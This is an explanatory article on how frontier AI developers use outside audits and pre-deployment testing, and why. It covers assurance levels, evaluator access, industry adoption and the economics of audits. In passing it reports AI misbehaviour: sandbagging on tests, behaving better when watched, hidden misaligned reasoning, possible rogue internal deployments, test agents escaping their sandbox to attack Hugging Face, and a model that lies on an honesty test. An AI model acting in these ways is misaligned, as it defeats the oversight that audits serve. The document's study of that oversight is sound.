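# Why frontier AI developers adopt third-party audits and pre-deployment safety testing

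## What are third-party audits and pre-deployment tests of AI?

A third-party audit of an AI company is a systematic examination by outsiders of whether its safety claims and practices meet stated criteria. A pre-deployment test is narrower and checks a particular AI model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards before the company releases it. Both concern frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). These developers routinely test their own models. Testing by outsiders is newer and largely voluntary. OpenAI began using outside testers with GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

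*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms that people use loosely. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a larger system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers both. An audit is a more structured assessment, in which a qualified party works systematically through an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the conclusion. For frontier AI, the paper also requires that auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information. So if a university group tests a public chatbot and publishes a score, that is an evaluation and a third-party assessment, but not an audit.

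### Testing a model, auditing a company, working inside it

Most outside scrutiny so far has consisted of testing individual models. The developer's own staff do the same kind of work with better access and more knowledge of the system, so an outsider's value depends on what they add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three ways outsiders can contribute. They can confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or reviewing its reasoning, apply their own methods to see whether the developer's conclusions hold, or provide expertise and extra staff. The Forum describes the third as less about evaluating safety claims than about extending what the developer can do.

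When auditing a company's safety practices as a whole, the auditor examines who decides on releases, which models staff use internally, whether staff follow written policies, and how well the company guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run without any of the safeguards). Brundage and colleagues argue that a confident judgement requires this wider view. An auditor might correctly find that the flagship chatbot is well guarded but never examine an internal model with broader permissions. If people then read that finding as true of the whole company, they make what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

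A compliance review is a limited version of the company-wide audit, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, meaning its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework would contain the risks. The distinction matters because a company can comply fully with a poor framework.

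Company-wide audits can also be done in-house. Banks and listed companies normally have an internal audit function that reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that internal auditors should in principle be able to see everything. External auditors rarely have that access. The paper also found little evidence that existing checks on frontier developers covered company-wide governance, rather than particular models and security certificates.

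Embedded evaluation places outside evaluators inside the developer, with access to internal systems and to staff they can question, so they see much of what an internal safety team sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. Many depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place it runs. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, though the point about timing holds regardless. The practice is new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company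 had begun giving one outside team employee-like access, and OpenAI followed a month later with a more restricted programme.

### One pre-deployment test, step by step

Developers usually work with testers under custom contracts that the public never sees, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements that let readers follow a test from beginning to end.

Third-party testing starts when the developer chooses whom to invite. OpenAI has its testers sign non-disclosure agreements. In the published excerpts, confidential information covers what OpenAI shows the tester, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers every tester compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models. Some testers decline the money, and OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

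The developer then chooses which version of the model to provide for testing. Training produces a series of saved snapshots, or checkpoints, and the tester may get an early one or one close to the finished product. The version later released to the public may have had further training or use different filters. Unless the tester can compare the two versions, it has to rely on the developer's account of how they differ.

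Testers can have different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, they send requests through an ordinary programming interface and read the replies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the freedom to retrain the model.

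When testing for dangerous capabilities, access to a model without its safeguards is possibly more important than access to its internals. If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may have blocked an answer it could have given. To tell which, the tester needs a version with the safeguards off, and OpenAI has let its biology and cybersecurity testers work both with and without them. It has also given some testers the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text produced before an answer, which can expose sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Developers can also share internal documents; for GPT-5, OpenAI shared selected results from its own evaluations. The developer decides how much access to give. By default, OpenAI offers testers models that are meant for the public or ready for production, and it grants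 more access when it accepts that the evaluation needs it.

Outside testers have the most freedom during the testing stage. They run sets of questions, stage scenarios, give the model long tasks to carry out alone, or try to break its safeguards. But the developer decides how long they have. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for biological risk before its release in September 2026. The agreed period was five business days, and SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four. According to the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators also had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test especially weakens reassuring results, because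 testers who find no dangerous capability may simply have run out of time to repair a faulty test or try a better prompt.

The results go to the developer first, so it can fix a problem and have the model tested again before release. The developer also decides which findings to act on. While preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. It then chose to publish which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

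The next stage is redaction and publication. OpenAI's contract requires testers to submit any publication for its written approval. OpenAI says that it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers have published full reports under these terms. But the contract's definitions are broader than that description suggests. In one excerpt, confidential information includes anything a tester discovers by using a "non-public model", a term that covers versions and snapshots the public does not have on the proposed publication date. On a plain reading, a finding about an early checkpoint, or about a model that the company shelved because of the finding, stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. The developer also writes its own summary of the testing in the system card, the document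 that accompanies a new model.

The release decision comes last and belongs to the developer. Outside testers supply evidence for it. They have no vote.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

These checks can vary so much that readers learn little from being told only that outsiders examined a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how far one can rely on an auditor's conclusion. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

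| Level | Typical duration and access | Example of a conclusion | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Feasible; early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, extensive documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Expected in early to mid-2026, given investment |
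| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | The accounts of computing power rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Uncertain; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections | Hardware checks and tamper-evident logs show that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Uncertain; perhaps late 2027 |

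The levels differ mainly in what the auditor must take on trust. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements and would miss anything deliberately hidden. An AAL-2 auditor works mostly from direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but still assumes that unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones and that the company is not lying. AAL-3 is the first level at which an auditor could expect to uncover most concealment, and under the paper's proposal someone other than the audited company would have to pay for it. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

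Only AAL-1 was achievable when the paper was published. The paper cites one of the first examples, a review by the non-profit METR of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The later dates in the table are rough guesses that depend on investment. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know auditing well but also have an interest in expanding it because their organisations would carry out such audits.

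### The outside evaluators

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR quotes, and a handful of names recur.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. It also reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce is a non-profit research group whose work includes checking developers' own evaluations for gaps. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. SecureBio, also a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology, and its Virology Capabilities Test was part of the outside testing of GPT-5.

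Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's tests cover cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and other national security matters. A government body has an advantage in these areas because some of the relevant knowledge is classified and developers may not have it.

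### Five dimensions of adoption

A developer that gives one non-profit four days with a black-box model and a developer that gives a team of auditors desks and laptops can both say that they use third-party assessment. "Adoption" therefore needs breaking down, and five dimensions cover most of what varies:

- Whether the developer admits outside evaluators at all, and for which of its models.
- When they come in: after release, in the last days before it, or during training and internal use.
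- How deep they can go. Charnock and colleagues split this into access to the model, information about it, and time to work. A developer can be generous with one of these and mean with the others.
- How often they return. An assessment may happen once, at each major release, or continuously, and developers frequently update their systems without inviting anyone back.
- Who may publish. Under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts the company approves every publication. Under the terms that Anthropic announced for METR in October 2026, as Reuters reported them, the company cannot veto findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say in public whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

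## How far has adoption gone, and how do developers differ?

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) were letting outsiders test their flagship models before release. There was little public sign that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or the leading Chinese developers were doing the same. The four developers that allowed testing gave testers very different amounts of time, access and freedom to publish. Most of what the public knows about those terms comes from the companies themselves.

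### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI opened early versions of GPT-4 to outside testers before launching it in March 2023. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text explicitly targeted frontier models. The companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders probe these models for dangers, but the text set no minimum for the testers' time or access.

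A year after the companies made their pledges, the news outlet Transformer checked whether they had kept them. Its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the United States still had no binding rules to make the companies follow through. Several people the reporters interviewed nonetheless thought the pledges were a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules.

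Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major American developers next promised world leaders, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks with risk thresholds that trigger specific safeguards. These commitments were also voluntary, and they were softer on outside testing. Companies could decide when external evaluations were appropriate, and they were to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing risk. xAI published a draft framework made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline.

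Wang, Huang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies had kept the eight commitments first made to the White House in 2023. They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies that had signed by then on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%. (Another version of the study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, puts the average at 52%.) The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%.

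These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, and they measure what companies disclosed. A company that invited outside testers but didn't disclose it would have scored badly, and companies have some reason not to publish the details of how they protect their model weights. The overall scores also cover all eight commitments, so a high score doesn't show that a company's outside testing was good.

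### Outsiders review a developer's own argument

In October 2025 METR reviewed a document in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage (acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe). This differed from the pledges, which were about testing models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might impose in future.

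METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and asked for further evidence, some of which it got in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low but thought parts of the reasoning were overconfident. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and METR found this claim vague about which tasks it covered. METR also said the model might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning (reasoning towards goals its developer did not intend) without Anthropic's tests making this obvious, though it thought this unlikely. It judged the redactions justified on balance, which nobody could have established from the public version alone.

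A second review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found several supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that the model might behave better when it could tell that it was being tested. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and it suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but it only becomes available after release, so a review that depends on it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

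METR published the third review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on 8 May. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI models automating AI research. According to METR, Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report, so the review seems to have had some effect. But the risk report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic already had a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview.

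In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to non-public information such as how staff used those models. One finding, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people knowing. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but METR (2026) says that none had editorial control. METR also says that it redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report states otherwise.

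METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development to date. METR is not a neutral judge, but the access does look like an advance. As of December 2025, the deepest private arrangements known to Brundage and colleagues consisted of API testing, limited internal documents, some chain of thought, models without refusals, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

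According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but another remains because METR can only do this work if companies keep giving it access.

### Who tests which model

The fullest comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. One of its 37 indicators covers external safety testing before release. The institute's staff read system cards, papers and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. DeepSeek and Alibaba of China, Mistral of France, and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI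 had not replied since the index began.

The table shows the institute's findings for one flagship model from each company, and the changes since the previous edition (Winter 2025). A "helpful-only" version of a model is one trained to answer any request, even a harmful one.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access, and its kind | May testers publish? | Change since the Winter 2025 edition |
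|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, CAISI; Gray Swan and FAR.AI on safeguards | Two to three weeks; helpful-only, chain of thought | Freely on the released model; pre-release results need approval | Same maximum time and terms |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Time not stated; pre-release versions, chain of thought | After company review and possible redaction | Apollo Research no longer listed |
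| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks; safety filters off | Company publishes its own summary | Testers now named; maximum time down from three to five weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design | Time not stated; helpful-only | Not stated | No outside testing mentioned for Llama 4 |
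| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not stated | Not stated | For Grok 4, xAI reported unnamed testers, over five weeks and a helpful-only model |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, by its own answer | None | Not applicable | For GLM-4.6, Z.ai reported tests by a Chinese state research academy |
| DeepSeek, V4; Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max; Mistral, Large 3 | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated | No mention for DeepSeek or Alibaba; Mistral not covered |

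Much of this relies on what the companies report about themselves. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. The periods of access come from the survey, as does everything in the 2025 entries for xAI and Z.ai. "Not stated" may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did.

The compilation also has small errors. The institute's summary lists only OpenAI as having disclosed whether outside tests came before or after internal use, but its own table includes Meta's answer too. The page also appears to print Google DeepMind's reply in OpenAI's column for the question of whether the released model was the one the company had tested. Google DeepMind replied that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations and had not mentioned them in the model card's summary.

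The times in the table are the longest that any one tester received, so others may have had far less. OpenAI reported more than two weeks for GPT-5.5, but SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra a few months later. Testers can also lose some of this time. Brundage and colleagues list interface faults that appear only after hours of testing, very low request limits, and developers updating the model halfway through, which invalidates earlier results.

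The number of outside testers is a poor measure of how closely a developer's models are scrutinised. Meta shows the largest change in the table, from no mention of outside testing to eight named organisations. But it describes the work of four of them (Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio and Frontier Design) as including threat modelling, experimental design and the interpretation of results. Much of this work, though it may be valuable, helps Meta with its own assessment rather than providing an independent one.

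Anthropic has the opposite profile. It is the company that had METR review its risk reports three times in seven months, but it looks the most closed of the four because only a government institute is listed as a tester for Opus 4.7. One of the index's expert reviewers criticised it for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The index recorded no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies, probably because it covered a single model from each and METR's reviews were of earlier Claude models. A reader needs both the index and METR's reviews to see that Anthropic has had repeated outside review but had few outsiders test Opus 4.7 before release.

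Developers also differ in when they test. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams were already using the model for ordinary work. Meta said its tests came before broad internal deployment, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the less flattering answer, but if a model can do harm inside the company, as METR's pilot suggested, its order leaves that period without an external check.

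Testers may also have financial ties to the developers. When the institute asked OpenAI about its testers' independence, the company named only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time, but says that the payments don't depend on the findings and that it checks each tester's independence beforehand.

xAI's entry is the hardest to interpret. The terms it reported in 2025, more than five weeks with a helpful-only model, were the most generous in that year's edition, but xAI named no testers and nobody outside could check. A year later the card for Grok 4.1 gave no details. Z.ai's change is puzzling as well. In 2025 it reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is subordinate to a government ministry, had evaluated "general safety issues". In 2026 it answered that it had commissioned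 no such testing. Its practice may have changed, or it may have read the question more strictly, since the survey asked about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company.

Seven experts then graded the companies on the evidence. For risk assessment as a whole, which includes internal testing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed. The experts had no fixed weights for the separate indicators, so the grades are a weaker measure of outside testing than the underlying entries. Expectations are also low, since a B requires only "limited external review".

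Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws, are a cheaper and more open form of external scrutiny. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on biological questions in GPT-5.5. Both require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Google's programme rewards reports of AI systems taking harmful actions on their own and lets researchers decide when to disclose their findings. Meta restricts its bounty for Meta AI to privacy and security problems, and xAI explicitly excludes model behaviour from its bounty. Bounties mostly test the defences of a product already in use, so they add little to what a company knows before release.

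### Releases without a current safety report

Outside testers can only check what a company decides to assess, and companies sometimes rely on an older assessment when they release a stronger model. In the best-documented recent case, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its safety framework to new evaluations whenever an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

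The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, according to an article by Gallagher that draws on the group's work. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When pressed, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further tests and that these supported the launch. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Even by Google's account, the public had no report on the tests that supposedly justified the launch.

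In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher responds that coding models increasingly act on their own, and that models which do so arguably pose a greater risk of escaping control.

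OpenAI published a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but critics disputed its contents. The model was the first that OpenAI classed as "High" for cybersecurity capability, and the critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher cites two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who found the wording unambiguous.

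Gallagher is arguing for stricter rules and chooses cases that support that argument, so these three are weak evidence of how often such things happen. In all three, however, the company interpreted its own policy in favour of release, and no outsider had the authority to decide beforehand whether the policy allowed it.

### What has moved and what has not

Of the five dimensions of adoption, depth has moved furthest. GPT-4's testers worked with early checkpoints, and by 2026 some outsiders were reading the raw chains of thought of unreleased models. But OpenAI's longest testing window was the same in both editions of the index, and Google DeepMind's got shorter.

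Developers' record on letting in outside testers is mixed. Meta has started to do so, while xAI has stopped disclosing whether it does. Testers now get earlier access and more freedom to publish, but mainly in METR's work. METR tested internal models and kept editorial control of its report. OpenAI's ordinary outside testers still finished after staff were widely using the model, and they still needed approval to publish pre-release results.

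The frequency of repeat evaluations has changed least. Brundage and colleagues describe third-party assessments as one-off snapshots, and Deep Think shows how quickly a snapshot can go out of date. The clearest sign of change before autumn 2026 was a pilot at OpenAI in which METR would assess the risks of automated research and loss of control on a regular schedule. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because this pilot had begun and partly because it was short of staff time. The embedded programmes of autumn 2026 go further towards regular assessment, but they are too new to have a record.

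## What does a developer gain from being audited?

Developers admitted most of the outsiders described so far voluntarily, which a company normally does only if it expects to come out ahead. One can write its decision as an inequality. The company should accept an audit if

*p* × *L* + *R* + *S* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the audit finds a serious fault that the company's own staff would have missed, and *L* is the loss the company avoids by fixing it. *R* is the extra revenue the audit brings in, minus the cost of serving the new customers. *S* is the amount the company saves on insurance, legal costs and raising capital. *C* is the cost of the audit, including staff time and any delay to a release.

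The numbers in this table are purely illustrative, in millions of dollars.

| Case | *p* × *L* | *R* | *S* | Total gain | *C* | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers reward the audit | 2% × 500 = 10 | 20 | 2 | 32 | 25 | Yes |
| Customers ignore it | 2% × 500 = 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 25 | No |
| Customers ignore it, but a fault would cost far more | 2% × 2,000 = 40 | 0 | 2 | 42 | 25 | Yes |

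Revenue explains the difference between the first two cases. If customers are indifferent to the audit, the company accepts it only if the company fears a loss above $1.15 billion or thinks the audit has more than a 4.6% chance of finding a fault that would cost $500 million.

The revenue effect need not be large. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and computing costs equalled 55% of that. If the other 45% counts as gain, the $20 million in the first case requires about $44 million in extra sales. That equals 44 customers who each spend $1 million a year, and Anthropic has more than 1,900 who spend at least that much. On these illustrative costs, an audit could pay for itself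 through an effect on sales too small to detect, though a sceptical finance department could just as easily assume that the effect is zero.

*L* includes only the company's own losses. If a model helps someone do $50 billion of damage and the developer pays $1 billion of that, *L* excludes the other $49 billion. An audit can therefore be worth having for the public and still look like a waste of money to the company.

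### Faults found before release

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2025 that the British and American government institutes had found weaknesses in their safeguards, which the companies then fixed. Brundage and colleagues cite the institutes' tests as evidence that outsiders can catch problems early enough for a developer to deal with them before release. But the companies chose what to report, and these cases don't show how often an outside test finds a fault that the company's own staff would have missed. Estimating that would also require knowing how many tests found nothing and how many of the faults staff would soon have found themselves.

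The number of faults an audit finds may also understate its benefit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company that expects outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If so, the audit also prevents some faults before auditors could find them.

As for *L*, late discovery is expensive even if nobody gets hurt. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that the company may discover a model's capabilities only after deployment and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so a withdrawal that upset either of them would put some of that revenue at risk.

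Auditors find only the kinds of fault they look for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weakness lay in OpenAI's test environment and its monitoring, so an outsider who tested a finished model through an ordinary programming interface would probably have missed it. An auditor with authority to examine internal testing would have had a better chance of finding it. The audits that could prevent the largest losses are therefore also more intrusive and cost more.

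### Customers and the economics of proof

Businesses that buy AI systems have reason to want audits. Few of them can evaluate a frontier model themselves, and Brundage and colleagues argue that one trusted assessment could serve them all. If something went wrong, a buyer could also cite the audit in court as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. Governments can go further and require audits of their suppliers.

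So far, however, buyers have not insisted on audits. Anthropic had just over 950 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2025, and more than 11,900 a year later. It grew this much without any company-wide audit on the public record, though METR reviewed three of its risk reports. The lack of an audit was clearly not a major obstacle, although more hospitals and banks might have signed up if there had been one.

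Economic theory offers a reason to expect more demand than this. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analysed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If they can't tell the systems apart, they pay 50 for each. A developer whose careful work costs more than 50 loses money, so it does less careful work or leaves the market. Average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and the next most careful developer faces the same choice. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI is prone to it, because careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones can make similar claims for less.

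Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, and can't lie about it, nearly all of them will do so without a law requiring it. Every developer above 50 proves its quality, since otherwise it gets 50. Buyers then know that a silent developer is below 50 and offer 25, so every developer above 25 proves its quality too. This continues until only the very worst stay silent, and buyers are right to treat silence as a sign of low quality.

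Boyan Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) adds a cost of disclosure. If proof costs 20, a developer with a quality of 40 keeps 20 after paying. It does equally well by staying silent, because buyers then value it at the average quality of developers below 40, which is also 20, so only developers above 40 pay for proof. When quality is spread evenly, the cut-off is twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 the cut-off is 100 and nobody discloses. Costly disclosure makes silence only mildly bad news, because buyers can't tell a silent developer at 38 from one at 3.

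Jovanovic also concluded that sellers in his model disclose more than is best for society, because disclosure costs money and only moves revenue from one seller to another. This doesn't apply to AI audits, because an audit can lead a developer to fix its system as well as describe it.

The split between developers that admit outsiders and those that disclose no outside testing fits Jovanovic's result at first sight. But the same split would appear if buyers paid no attention to audits and the more open companies had other motives. Several of the premises behind these models also hold poorly for AI:

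- *Sellers know their own quality.* AI developers often don't. Anthropic's prospectus concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", as Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes. If a company may simply never have run a test, its silence doesn't tell buyers that it is hiding a bad result.
- *Buyers can tell what has been proved.* The label "externally tested" doesn't reveal how deep the testing went. If buyers treat a brief test and a thorough one alike, a developer has no commercial reason to pay for the thorough one.
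- *Sellers can't lie.* Laws against fraud support this premise, but only if someone eventually checks the claim. The same goes for half-truths, which a developer can tell by publishing the flattering part of an assessment.
- *Buyers care about the quality in question.* This is the weakest premise. A company that buys an AI agent worries that it will delete files, leak data or invent facts. If the same model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything.

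The last of these matters most for *R*. Customers may pay extra for evidence of reliability and data security, but a developer can get certificates for those without letting anyone examine its most dangerous capabilities. Customers also care a great deal about how well the model performs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, largely because its models compared poorly with rivals' for a period. If he is right, a few months of weaker performance can cost a developer far more than an audit is likely to bring in.

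### Insurance

Insurers could put a price on safety by charging audited companies less. A finance department could then look up the value of *S*.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to build such a market. According to Fortune (2025), it launched in July 2025 with $15 million to combine insurance, auditing and certification for AI agents, and its investors included one of Anthropic's co-founders. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes the first policy, which covers an agent made by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs against data leaks and financial losses caused by invented answers.

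This links audits to insurance in practice, but for products that businesses build or buy, not for the largest developers' worst risks. Those developers might still benefit indirectly, because Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, which would give those businesses a financial reason to prefer such models. How much this is worth depends on how many buyers and insurers accept the certificate, and Zeltser considers that still an open question in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC also has a stake in the argument. Two of its staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and it helps fund AVERI, the institute that Brundage co-founded to promote such audits, as he discloses in *The Launch of AVERI*.

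Many established insurers are moving the other way. The Insurance Services Office, which writes much of the standard wording for American policies, has a form effective from January 2026 that excludes from general liability cover bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury attributable to generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to a review of filings that Bloomberg Law cites. Some of these exclusions may never be used. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so yet, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*.

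An insurer that excludes AI from its policies won't charge less for an audited model, which removes the incentive a discount would create. But exclusions could also push businesses towards specialist policies, whose insurers often test the technology before agreeing to cover it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls these tests a "de facto audit" and reports that insurers sell such policies to big developers partly to reassure regulators and investors.

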